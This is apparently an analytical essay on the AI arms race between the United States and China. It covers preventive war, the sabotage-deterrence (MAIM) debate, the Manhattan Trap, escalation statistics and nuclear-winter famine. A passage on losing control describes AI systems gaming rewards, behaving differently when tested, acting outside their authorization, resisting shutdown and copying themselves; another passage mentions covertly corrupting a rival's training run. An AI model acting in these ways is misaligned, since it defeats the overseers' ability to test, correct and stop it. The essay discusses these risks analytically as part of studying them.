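| 0.1 | 0.02 | 59% |

The problem arises only if the chance of winning falls by more than the two sides' combined losses from war. This is somewhat reassuring, because both sides' losses in a nuclear war would be far greater than 0.2. But a government might expect to lose little from a limited attack on a few data centres, which would put such an attack in the last row. That comparison is rough, since the attack could delay the rival but wouldn't win the whole dispute.

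The declining state also has to believe that the shift is coming. Let r be the probability it assigns to the rival's project producing this advantage, and suppose the balance otherwise stays even. The most it can expect from the rival later is then 0.2r + 0.6(1 − r). If the state gives the future 90% of the weight, war is the better choice only when r is above two thirds, and few leaders today are that sure about superintelligence.

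Rendall and colleagues give similar reasons for doubting that a preventive war is likely. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction, and both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. But the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. Rendall and colleagues think a government would be most likely to take such a risk if it saw a rival's AI going through an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems quickly design better successors. In the example, seeing this might raise r from a few percent to nearly 1 within weeks.

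Katzke and Futerman cite an AI-race wargame in which players who were falling behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. The designers had told the players what the technology could do. The result is therefore better evidence of how leaders would act if they already believed in a decisive advantage than of whether real leaders will come to believe in one.

### Mutual sabotage as deterrence

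The same fear might also keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argue that the great powers are already approaching a kind of deterrence. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

The argument for deterrence begins with a state that tries to build superintelligence. If it keeps control of the system, it may dominate its rivals, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project whether or not they expect it to succeed. They could begin covertly, for example by corrupting a training run so that the model comes out worse and nobody knows why. If the project continued, they could move on to open cyberattacks and finally to physical strikes. Delaney's *Crucial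 considerations in ASI deterrence* explains that the targets would include data centres and their power supply. A state that expects these attacks has little reason to start the project.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose safeguards for this arrangement. They want governments to say in advance which actions would provoke which responses, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a general war. They also want data centres to be far from cities, so that a strike would kill few people. And they want governments to have some way to see what happens in one another's data centres, because otherwise a government may sabotage a rival's harmless project.

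*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) doesn't count MAIM as a form of racing, because it slows both sides down. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, and many researchers see it as the step before superintelligence. But mutual sabotage has an important weakness compared with nuclear deterrence. A state can punish a nuclear attack after it happens, as long as some of its missiles survive. If superintelligence brings a decisive advantage, nobody can punish the winner afterwards, so sabotage has to succeed before a rival builds superintelligence.

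The threat of sabotage deters a state from racing only if the sabotage is likely to succeed. Suppose a state values winning the race at 1, mutual restraint at 0.5, and having its project sabotaged at 0.3, because the state would have wasted a lot of money. If sabotage stops the project with probability s, racing is worth 1 − 0.7s on average, which is worse than restraint only when s is above about 71%. A rival that detects 80% of projects in time and stops 80% of those would stop only 64% overall, so the state would still race.

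### Objections to mutual sabotage

In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis, writing for himself rather than for the whole institute, questions whether sabotage could come in time. MAIM assumes that rivals can detect and interrupt some level of progress early enough to prevent smarter-than-human systems. If rivals set that threshold low, they will have to attack ordinary commercial projects, but if they set it high, they may notice only after the dangerous work is done. Abecassis compares the idea with a 2023 proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, to enforce an international moratorium by bombing a "rogue datacenter" if necessary. Yudkowsky's proposal rests on an agreement that would define a violation, whereas under MAIM each state decides for itself what it will tolerate.

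Like Abecassis, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that powerful states have enough strategic foresight to consider aggressive measures against a rival racing to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answer in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that national-security officials will understand the stakes. They add that if a state let AI systems design their own successors with little human oversight, even its allies would be gravely concerned, because a loss of control would threaten them too.

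The sceptics seem closer to the truth for now. Jack Shanahan, who helped create Project Maven, told Pruet and colleagues that decision-makers face "massive uncertainty", with some people telling them that AI will end the human race and others that it can't add four-digit numbers. Officials may well take superintelligence seriously and still disagree about whether a particular training run justifies an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja have a stronger case for the future, because a few frightening demonstrations could change officials' minds quickly.

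Even a government with good foresight may not dare to act. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival's ostensibly harmless activity. They draw on Wildeford and Delaney and on a working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND. Cyberattacks carry less risk of war, but it is unclear whether they would be enough. Rendall and colleagues cite differing views on this, including a commentary by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr on the proposal.

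The worst problem may be that the threat of sabotage encourages states to protect themselves against it. They can disconnect their data centres from the internet, vet their staff and keep spare copies of their models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats of ballistic attack alone, a situation they call dangerously unstable. A rival would then have to choose between accepting the project and firing missiles at a nuclear power. Katzke and Futerman add that tight security usually means concentrating the work in a few places, which makes a single military strike more tempting.

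MAIM therefore explains why states might attack each other's AI projects more convincingly than it shows how to keep the peace. Sabotage may be easy enough to happen often when projects are poorly secured, while strong security leaves only the most dangerous kinds possible.

### Two arguments for speed

Aschenbrenner thinks the United States should try to win the race. He mainly fears that a dictatorship with superintelligence could stay in power permanently, since it could watch and manipulate everyone and would never need the loyalty of human soldiers. He also argues that a clear American lead would be safer than a close race, because the United States could use part of its lead to pause and work on safety. Washington could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

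Suppose, using invented figures, that a new system has a 20% chance of escaping human control and that every six months of safety work halves this risk. If the leading side spends a one-year lead on safety work, the risk falls to 5%. With a three-month lead, it falls only to about 14% before the rival catches up. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months, which would be enough to reduce the risk to about 9%. Aschenbrenner is right that a larger lead would help, provided the leading side spends it on safety and the rival doesn't speed up or attack in the meantime.

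Rendall and colleagues doubt each of these conditions. Aschenbrenner seems to assume that China would not start a preventive war to stop the United States from reaching superintelligence. The United States would then have to frighten China into accepting its safety rules, or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. It would also have to want safety rules, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would do what its makers intend.

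The idea of winning the race has nonetheless spread. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and in September 2026 Trump proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by Marine Corps University Press, Zweibelson (2026) wants the "Free World" to win while averting the existential risks that any winner would still face. His article opens with an imagined future in which an American AI takes over the country's defences in 2030. Within 12 hours a Chinese AI decides this is a threat and attacks, and the two systems destroy nearly all advanced technology. The scenario illustrates the objection to Aschenbrenner well, because the attack comes just when the United States seems to have secured its lead.

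In *Racing Toward Clarity* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating the development of AGI could make relations between great powers more stable, because it would shorten the period in which governments have to guess what AGI can do. Rendall and colleagues list her among those who think that AI could also reduce wars caused by misjudgment, since it may be less subject to the emotions and mental limits that mislead human leaders.

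Better information would help if the danger were that both sides overestimated their chances, but in the commitment problem both states have complete information and still fight. Better information could even make war more likely if it showed the declining state that its rival was about to pull ahead.

A slower shift in power also leaves more room for bargaining. In the example of the two states, let the future now carry 90% of the weight. If the declining state's chance of winning drops from 0.5 to 0.1 all at once, the best peace is worth 0.28 to it, less than the 0.4 it expects from war. If the chance drops in four equal steps, with a new settlement before each, the rival can make large concessions in four rounds instead of one. The best peace is then worth about 0.48, so the two states can avoid war. Kreps may be right that uncertainty is dangerous, but this calculation is a reason to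 reduce it through inspections or shared test results, without speeding up the technology.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence are also reasons to avoid one. People who want to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If so, they argue, a rival would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack the data centres or chip factories before the project was finished.

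They see only three ways around this danger. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing and the United States would have no rival to beat. The United States might keep its project secret, but that is unlikely when the project needs enormous buildings, a lot of electricity and thousands of staff. Or China might hold back because it thinks it can win, but it would only think so in a very close race, where neither country has enough of a lead to slow down for safety. Spying creates a similar dilemma, because a rival that can steal the research will keep up, while being unable to steal it gives the rival more reason to attack.

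This argument is strong against anyone who is certain that superintelligence would be decisive, but weaker against someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of that. In the earlier example, a 30% chance would make r too low to justify an attack, but it might still justify racing to build the system as insurance.

Their other main claim is that the race is a "trust dilemma", another name for the Stag Hunt. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Restraint is then the better choice for a state that thinks its rival has more than a one in nine chance of also holding back.

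The threshold is so low because they consider racing terrible even for the winner. Someone who expects the race to end without war or loss of control might put mutual racing at 6 and racing alone at 8, which would raise the threshold to 75%. The title of a 2025 RAND study of the AGI race by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon instead refers to a Prisoner's Dilemma. The disagreement is mainly about how dangerous the technology and the race are, which game theory can't determine.

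Katzke and Futerman's numerical example shows how easily a government could decide to race. In it, the United States is close to superintelligence and thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, which it considers just as bad as losing control. Racing therefore looks safer, but this comparison leaves out the risk that the American project itself provokes a war. If that risk is above about 11%, and the war would be equally disastrous, the total danger from racing exceeds 20% and the United States should hold back.

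They also warn that winning the race could destroy the democracy it was meant to protect. Whoever controlled a system stronger than every foreign army could also overpower the courts, Congress and the rest of the American armed forces. A company director or a small group of officials could use it for a coup. A secret, hurried project would make this more likely, because few outsiders would know who controlled the system or what orders it would obey.

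Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. The philosopher Leonard Dung contributed to that paper, to *Against racing to AGI* and to the article by Rendall and colleagues, so the three are not fully independent.

### Losing control while trying to win

Rendall and colleagues name three risks of the race to superintelligence. A state's rival may overtake it, since at most one can win, and the race may lead to war. Arms races have always carried these two risks, but in this one humanity could also lose control of the technology, and then even the country that finished first would lose.

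Control is difficult because developers train AI systems partly by rewarding behaviour that looks right, which may not be the behaviour they want. A system may find an unintended way to earn the reward. Systems with quite different goals can also behave identically during training and differently afterwards. Tests are less reliable than they should be because leading systems can often recognise a test and sometimes change their behaviour in response. Rendall and colleagues also point to incidents in 2026 in which AI agents acted outside their authorization. A superintelligent system with the wrong goal would be much harder to stop, because gaining resources and preventing shutdown would help it achieve almost any goal. It might copy itself to other computers or persuade people to protect it.

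The size of the existential risk from power-seeking AI is disputed. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that the risk is large or that there is none. The case against racing doesn't depend on a precise estimate, because racing would raise the risk whatever its starting level.

The race makes AI less safe mainly by taking time and people away from safety work. A developer with a rival close behind has more reason to cut corners, as in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, and might release a system with only a partial fix for a known flaw. Secrecy adds to the danger because outside researchers can't find flaws in a system they have never seen, and American and Chinese scientists can't easily share solutions. Katzke and Futerman add that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage only if it improved extremely fast, and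 in that case a method for controlling it might stop working within a month.

Even rival governments have a reason to be careful, because none wants to lose control of its own systems. But they may accept a high risk of this if they fear defeat more. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when Manhattan Project scientists considered whether the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere, saying it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

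How much risk of losing control of AI an official should accept depends on how bad they consider Chinese domination. An official who sees a 20% chance of domination and considers it as bad as extinction should accept up to a 20% risk of losing control to prevent it. One who considers domination a tenth as bad should accept only 2%. If China starts racing in response and its chance of success rises to 60%, these limits rise to 60% and 6%. By racing, each side can therefore lead the other to take risks it would have rejected before.

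The most careful developer can't protect everyone from the least careful one, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. If each of five independent teams has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 41%. A 2020 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those projects probably never had the computing power to build anything dangerous, but a government can provide it by funding a crash programme.

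## How a great-power war could threaten civilization

A race to superintelligence might provoke a war, but even a war between the United States and China would threaten civilization only if the fighting grew far beyond most wars in history, the damage spread well outside the countries involved, and the survivors could not rebuild. Researchers have fairly good data on how wars grow, much weaker evidence on how far the damage would spread, and hardly any on whether the survivors could recover.

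### How a smaller war draws in great powers

Great powers often join wars that began as disputes between other countries. Chinese ships have confronted Philippine vessels near Second Thomas Shoal, a reef in the South China Sea, and the United States has a treaty to defend the Philippines. A deadly collision there could force the United States to choose between fighting China and abandoning an ally.

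Kempkey and colleagues split this path into four terms that multiply together:

Yearly risk of great-power war = smaller wars per year × share that draw in great powers on opposing sides × share of those that escalate × share of escalations that nobody defuses

They give no values for the terms, so the ones here are invented. Suppose five smaller wars start each year, 20% of them draw in rival great powers, 10% of those escalate towards a direct clash, and leaders fail to defuse 2% of the escalations. The yearly risk is then 5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, or one great-power war every 500 years on average.

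| Effect of AI | Drawn in | Escalate | Defused | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% | 98% | 0.20% |
| Makes all three worse | 25% | 15% | 95% | 0.94% |
| Makes the first two worse but helps to defuse crises | 25% | 15% | 99% | 0.19% |

The success rate in defusing crises has the largest effect here. A fall of only three percentage points, from 98% to 95%, would multiply the failures by 2.5. A rise to 99% would halve them, which is enough to cancel the harm from the other two changes.

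Kempkey and colleagues think AI is likely to increase great-power involvement in conflicts and escalation, and somewhat likely to make de-escalation harder. Cheap autonomous weapons make it easier to help one side and deny doing so, and such a weapon might mistake a great power's ship for a target. Fake videos could also make leaders doubt genuine messages during a crisis. The researchers judge only the direction of these effects, and accept that the total effect may be small.

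None of the Cold War's dozens of proxy wars led to a direct war between the superpowers, but the risk could still have been substantial. If there were 40 such wars, each with a 7% chance of escalating to direct war, there would be about a 5% chance that none did. Kempkey and colleagues argue that the risk was high and that the superpowers managed it well, though sometimes only just. American early-warning systems averaged nearly three moderately serious false alarms a week between 1977 and 1984, and someone had to assess each one.

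Backing a proxy may also help a state avoid a larger war. Russia fought through proxies in eastern Ukraine from 2014, and its confrontation with NATO became much more dangerous only after Russia invaded openly in 2022.

American and Chinese armies have already fought each other, in Korea from 1950 to 1953, in a war that began between Koreans. That precedent is worrying, although both governments would probably be more careful today because China now has nuclear weapons, which it lacked then.

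### How deadly wars become

Most wars between states stay small. In a standard dataset of 95 such wars from 1823 to 2003, the median war killed about 7,900 people in battle, and 79% ended within two years. But the Second World War killed more than 16.6 million in battle, over 2,000 times the median.

The British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson argued in the mid-20th century that the sizes of wars follow a power law, with many small wars and a few enormous ones. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tested this with modern methods and found that a power law fits the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. Among these, the frequency of wars with x deaths is proportional to x^−1.53. Adding up all wars with at least x deaths gives a frequency proportional to x^−0.53. Wars with at least 10x deaths are therefore 10^−0.53, or about 30%, as common as wars with at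 least x.

*Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) gives a range of about 1.5 to 1.7 for the exponent, based on the work of several researchers. A war at least ten times as deadly is 32% as likely at the low end of that range and 20% as likely at the high end. The gap widens for deadlier wars. If the curve continued from 7,061 deaths to 8 billion, roughly the world's population, an exponent of 1.53 would make a war of that size about eleven times as likely as an exponent of 1.7 would.

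Clauset calculates that if wars keep breaking out at the historical rate, each century has a 43% chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War. A rough check gives 37%. About 52 wars would start in a century, 54% of them would exceed 7,061 deaths, and 1.6% of those would reach 16.6 million, which makes an average of 0.46 such wars per century and a 37% chance of at least one. Clauset's figure is probably higher because he averages over many versions of the curve, including some that make very deadly wars more likely.

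Large wars seem to have become rarer since 1945. Only five wars with more than about 26,600 battle deaths began between 1940 and 2003, compared with ten between 1914 and 1939. However, a lull at least that quiet appeared by chance in 62% of Clauset's simulations. The current lull would have to last about another century to be good statistical evidence that the risk had changed. The risk may still have declined modestly, because a sample of 95 wars is too small to reveal such a change. Nuclear deterrence is a plausible cause of such a decline, but nuclear weapons have also made the worst possible war much worse.

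In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) examined yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008. They found that large wars usually grew because the fighting intensified, not because it was intense from the start or lasted unusually long. Each further year of war carried about a 10% risk that the killing would roughly double and about a 1% risk that it would increase tenfold or more. If those risks are independent from year to year, a war that lasts another five years has about a 41% chance of at least one doubling and about a 5% chance of at least one tenfold jump.

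Very large civil wars tended to calm down, but Clauset and colleagues found no such tendency in large wars between states. The evidence on wars between states is thinner, since the yearly data covered only 22 of them. To reproduce the sizes of these wars, the researchers adjusted their civil war model by multiplying the initial deaths by 20 and letting the fighting change twice as fast. The adjusted model fits well, but they already knew the historical record when they chose the adjustments.

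The political scientist Bear Braumoeller argued in *Only the Dead* (2019) that leaders hate to lose, so they make one reasonable-looking decision after another to keep fighting, and the war grows without anyone having planned it. According to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), he calculated a 2% chance that a war with more than 1,000 battle deaths would become as devastating to combatants as the First World War.

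These datasets leave out most of what would make a modern war a threat to civilization. They count battle deaths but not civilians who starve, and they include no war in which both sides used nuclear weapons. Extending the curve to human extinction assumes that the causes of past wars would still determine the death toll in a very different kind of war.

### Famine after a nuclear war

Most of the people killed by a nuclear war could be in countries that no warhead hit. Bombs dropped on cities would start huge fires. If the fires were hot enough, their soot would rise into the stratosphere, above the rain that normally washes smoke out of the air. The soot could stay there for years, blocking sunlight and cooling the ground. Harvests would then fail in countries far from the fighting.

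In 2022, researchers combined climate, crop and fishery models to estimate how many people would have no food at the end of the second year. The table gives three of their scenarios.

| War | Weapons used on cities | Soot, million tonnes | Direct deaths | People without food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smaller | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, larger | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
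| United States, its allies, Russia and China | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the largest war modeled, calories from major crops would fall by around 90% within three or four years. Roughly 80% of people in the countries covered would starve, based on their 2010 population of about 6.7 billion.

The death toll depends on people's behaviour as well as the weather. The figures assume that international food trade stops and that people eat half of the grain now fed to animals. If people shared food equally across the world, wasted none at home and ate all the crops now fed to livestock, there would in principle be enough for everyone, even after a war that produced 47 million tonnes of soot and could otherwise starve 2.5 billion people. Governments would surely not cooperate that well after a nuclear war, but emergency plans for trade and rationing could save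 a very large number of lives. Such plans would help much less in the largest war, where ending household waste would reduce the number without food by only about 260 million.

All these estimates depend on the amount of soot, which is uncertain. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent review requested by Congress, lists doubts at every stage of the process. Researchers know little about how much there is to burn in a modern city, whether rubble would burn or only smoulder, when separate fires would merge into a firestorm, and how much soot they would give off. They also can't predict well how high the smoke would rise or how much of it rain would remove. The height is crucial because soot lower in the atmosphere comes down fairly quickly, while soot in the stratosphere can last for years.

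The National Academies' committee ran no climate model, so it offered no better estimate of the cooling. Its scenario for a large war uses 2,000 warheads, less than half the number in the 150-million-tonne case. The committee also expects states to use about half of their arsenals and wants future studies to include targets outside cities. This suggests that 150 million tonnes of soot is too high for most wars that could happen today. But if the soot estimates are right, 500 weapons used on cities would produce 47 million tonnes, and a war with 2,000 warheads could easily include that many strikes on cities.

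The committee urged researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes", according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. This is sensible, but the committee's doubts are not reassuring, because if researchers don't know how much soot a burning city produces, the true amount could be higher than their estimates as well as lower. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, fairly describes scientists as divided, but their disagreement does not show that nuclear winter is a myth.

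### Damage without a nuclear exchange

Even without nuclear weapons, a war could in theory threaten civilization. The main possibilities are cyberattacks, engineered diseases, a breakdown of shared information, permanent rule by one state, and a hurried AI project escaping human control.

In December 2015 a cyberattack cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine, but operators restored it within hours by switching equipment manually. A blackout across a whole continent would be far more serious, because water pumps, fuel stations and food deliveries all need electricity. The blackout would probably have to last for months to cause a collapse, and nobody has shown that a cyberattack alone could keep the power off that long. AI could help both attackers and defenders. The danger would be greater if missiles also destroyed transformers and kept repair crews away.

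Disease can kill tens of millions of people. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) puts the toll of the 1918 influenza pandemic at 50 to 100 million. States have also developed biological weapons, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after signing the treaty that banned them. The claims that someone could engineer a disease much worse than natural ones, and that AI would supply the missing skill, are still conjecture. Kempkey and colleagues think AI is likely to help terrorists attempt attacks and succeed in them, but they are less sure that it would make the attacks deadlier, since many physical obstacles remain. A government laboratory can overcome more of these obstacles. Governments have a strong reason not to release a contagious disease, which could easily spread back to their own people, but a government facing defeat might take that risk, or a wartime laboratory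 might have an accident.

Forged information is common, but a general breakdown of shared information is much more speculative. In 2022 a fake video showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender. He quickly denied it, and Ukraine kept fighting. Kempkey and colleagues cite a survey in which 75% of UN peacekeepers said disinformation affected their safety, but the survey measured peacekeepers' perceptions and doesn't show whether governments can still function. False information is more likely to contribute to a disaster than to cause one alone. For example, a leader who can't tell whether a rival's apology is genuine may reject it, which would make crises less likely to end peacefully.

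Permanent domination by one state has no precedent, since every empire so far has lost power or broken up. Governments already use AI to watch and censor their citizens, so some of the necessary tools exist. The conjecture is that a state with very capable AI could defeat or intimidate every nuclear rival and then prevent rebellions, coups and succession disputes forever, though it might fail at any of these. Grey and Segerie class such a regime with human extinction, even if few people died in the war, because the loss would be permanent.

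### Why the damage might stay limited

New military technology often spreads slowly. Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the speed depends on how much money and reorganisation a technology requires. Aircraft carriers required a lot of both, and most navies never built an effective carrier force. If military AI needs new command structures, good data and years of training, small states and armed groups may be unable to use most of it for a long time. Kempkey and colleagues accept that this would delay or weaken the effects they predict.

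Cheap weapons can spread much faster. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. These attacks required human skill and ordinary drones, not advanced AI, so they don't refute Horowitz. But they show how quickly a weapon can spread when it needs little money or reorganisation. Slow diffusion is also less reassuring about the great powers, which have the money to adopt AI first.

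Another reason for hope is that wars may become harder to expand as they grow. Clare and Martin (2022), in *How bad could a war get*, describe an argument by Claudio Cioffi-Revilla and Manus Midlarsky that enormous wars are rarer than a power law predicts. On this argument, the public presses governments harder to stop as more people suffer, and the logistics and diplomacy become too complicated to manage. Clare and Martin aren't fully convinced. The argument is reasonable for a long conventional war, but public pressure could hardly stop a nuclear exchange that lasted an afternoon. Public pressure might also weaken if machines did more of the fighting and fewer soldiers died.

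Societies have also recovered from terrible losses. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's population, and the war of 1864 to 1870 may have killed more than half of Paraguay's, though that estimate is very uncertain. Grey and Segerie mention an analysis according to which a collapse with no recovery is possible but extremely unlikely.

In the largest war in the famine table, about 1.4 billion people would still have food, roughly the world's population in the 1870s, though fewer would under less favourable assumptions about how people use the remaining food. If those 1.4 billion grew by 1% a year, it would take about 160 years to return to 6.7 billion. But population growth is only part of recovery, and Paraguay could still trade with countries that had not been through its war. After a global famine there might be no such countries, or only a few like Australia and New Zealand,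 where food losses are milder in the models. Survivors would have books, metals and machines that people in the 1870s lacked, but also broken supply chains and perhaps continuing violence. Extinction therefore seems much less likely than collapse, although there is no close historical comparison for how long a global recovery would take.

### Why the probability estimates differ so much

Clare and Martin used Braumoeller's curve to estimate the chance of even larger wars before 2100. The table lists their results with the other published figures.

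| Source | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clauset | War at least as deadly as the Second World War | 100 years | 43% |
| Braumoeller, in the Mershon Center's account | Battle deaths above 1% of the world's population | 100 years | 13% |
| Clare and Martin | War twice as deadly as the Second World War | Until 2100 | 18% |
| Clare and Martin | War that kills 8 billion people | Until 2100 | 1.2% |

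These estimates come largely from the same data on past wars, so they are not independent. None of them models AI. A 2022 forecast that also used personal judgement gave a 35% chance of a serious direct conflict between great powers by 2100, but only a 10% chance of a war deadlier than the Second World War.

The extinction estimate is the weakest. Clare and Martin point out that other curves fit the data about as well as a power law and can give very different answers for wars larger than any on record. *Can a war cause human extinction* argues that the risk is tiny. In a reply, Clare accepted that his earlier estimates were too high because he had not allowed enough for other curves, but he thought the rebuttal went too far in the other direction. One alternative curve gives a risk of exactly zero. This can happen if a curve's maximum death toll is below the world's population, but past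 wars can't show where the real limit lies.

Forecasts about nuclear war also vary widely. Clare and Martin report that forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 45% chance of more than 4 billion deaths if at least 1,000 nuclear weapons exploded. On a similar question, the forecast was a 2% chance of extinction. Both can be right, because a war could kill half of humanity without killing everyone. But few people had made forecasts, and Clare and Martin thought the 45% was too high.

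Multiplying uncertain probabilities makes the range even wider. The next table gives invented low and high guesses for each step on one path from war to collapse.

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| A great-power war happens this century | 10% | 40% |
| Someone uses nuclear weapons in it | 10% | 50% |
| The exchange becomes large | 10% | 60% |
| Global collapse follows | 10% | 70% |
| All four steps | 0.01% | 8.4% |

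No single row covers more than a sevenfold range, but the lowest and highest results differ by a factor of 840. Reaching either extreme would take a guess that is too low or too high at every step, which is unlikely if the errors are independent. In that case many of them cancel out, and if each row is a 90% range, the 90% range for the whole path is about 0.05% to 1.6%. But the errors may well be related. Someone who underestimates leaders' willingness to use one nuclear weapon will probably also underestimate their willingness to use hundreds, which makes results near the extremes more likely.

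The calculation also covers only one path to disaster. An engineered disease or a hurried AI project could cause one without any of the last three steps, so a complete estimate would have to add those risks. Estimating the chance of permanent collapse would also require multiplying by the chance that survivors never recover. If that chance is anywhere between 1% and 20%, the highest estimate becomes nearly 17,000 times the lowest, up from 840 times.

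## The arguments for restraint and the replies to them

Governments have to decide how to arm themselves, whether the risk of collapse is closer to 0.01% or 8%. Some arguments for restraint would hold even if that risk were zero, because they concern the people weapons kill in any war. Others depend heavily on assumptions about how rivals will behave, and the case for arming is strongest against those.

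### May a machine decide who dies?

Pope Leo XIV, in his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2026, criticised leaders for delegating decisions about life and death to machines. Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, has urged governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people. Put simply, the moral argument is:

1. It is wrong to kill someone unless a person has judged that there is enough reason to do so.
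2. An autonomous weapon compares sensor readings with a target profile, which is not a judgement of that kind.
3. It is therefore wrong to let autonomous weapons kill people, however accurate they are.

Defenders of autonomous weapons can question whether a human has to make a judgement about each person attacked. A gunner who shells a wood 20 kilometres away never sees the people in it, and few people think artillery is wrong for that reason. An officer who launches an autonomous drone has at least judged that enemy soldiers are in the area and that the attack is worth the risk to anyone else there.

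This reply works well for a drone that searches one trench for ten minutes, but badly for one that searches a province for a week, because nobody could know whom it would find. The moral argument therefore supports limits on area, time and type of target more clearly than a ban on every autonomous weapon. It also extends to some systems that formally keep a human in the loop, although its supporters usually don't take it that far. A person who had 36 seconds to approve each target may not have judged much either.

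### Who answers for a mistake?

*Killer Robots* (2007), by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, argues that using autonomous weapons is unethical because a war is fought justly only if someone can fairly be blamed for the deaths in it, and these weapons leave nobody to blame. The programmer may have warned that the weapon could choose badly, the commander couldn't foresee its choice, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Human Rights Watch made a related legal case for a ban in 2015, arguing that prosecutors would struggle to prove criminal intent when a weapon did something its users had not expected.

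The best reply is that criminal liability is only one kind of responsibility. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do with any weapon, and a commander who sends an unreliable one over a town is reckless even if he didn't foresee exactly what it would hit. Human errors don't reliably lead to trials either. The United States prosecuted nobody for shooting down the Iranian airliner in 1988, though it agreed in 1996 to pay the victims' families $61.8 million.

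That example shows that the gap in responsibility is older than AI, but the gap may still do harm. More software could widen it by adding programmers and testers to the people who can blame one another. Governments could narrow it by naming, before each launch, one officer who is responsible for where and how long the weapon searches. Investigators could also use computer logs to check exactly what that officer saw. The legal argument is a good reason for such rules, but a weaker one for a ban.

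### Does everyone lose a race?

The prudential argument appeals to self-interest. It holds that both sides would be better off stopping, because their build-ups cancel each other out while both spend money and face accidents and a higher risk of war. The technology strategist Alvin Graylin makes a version of this argument in NPR's *A tech strategist's take on why the U.S. and China should work* (2025), calling on the United States and China to end the AI arms race and collaborate. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, adds that strategic doctrine and arms control made the Cold War more stable, and that the AI race has neither.

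A government can accept all of these arguments for restraint and still arm if, as in the payoff tables, it distrusts its rival too much to hold back.

Writing in Fortune (2026), Boris Babic and Brian Wong call the "AI race" a misnomer and object to zero-sum thinking, in which one country's gain is always another's loss. They have a good point about civilian AI, since a Chinese program that finds a new drug does Americans no harm. The argument is much less convincing for weapons, because a navy that gets better at finding its rival's ships leaves the rival worse off.

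### Should a state hold back first?

Supporters of unilateral restraint think one state can break the deadlock by itself. They argue that a rival arms partly out of fear, that a visible concession reduces this fear, and that the state loses little if the weapon it gives up wasn't very useful. The psychologist Charles Osgood developed the idea in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He wanted a state to announce a small concession, carry it out, and go further only if its rival responded in kind.

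Reciprocal restraint without a treaty has worked at least once. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from overseas bases and ships. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet steps eight days later.

Opponents of restraint argue that it binds only states that keep their word, so a promise to stop shifts power to those that break it. In 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning them three years later, then secretly expanded its programme. Ken Alibek, who became one of the programme's leaders, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement.

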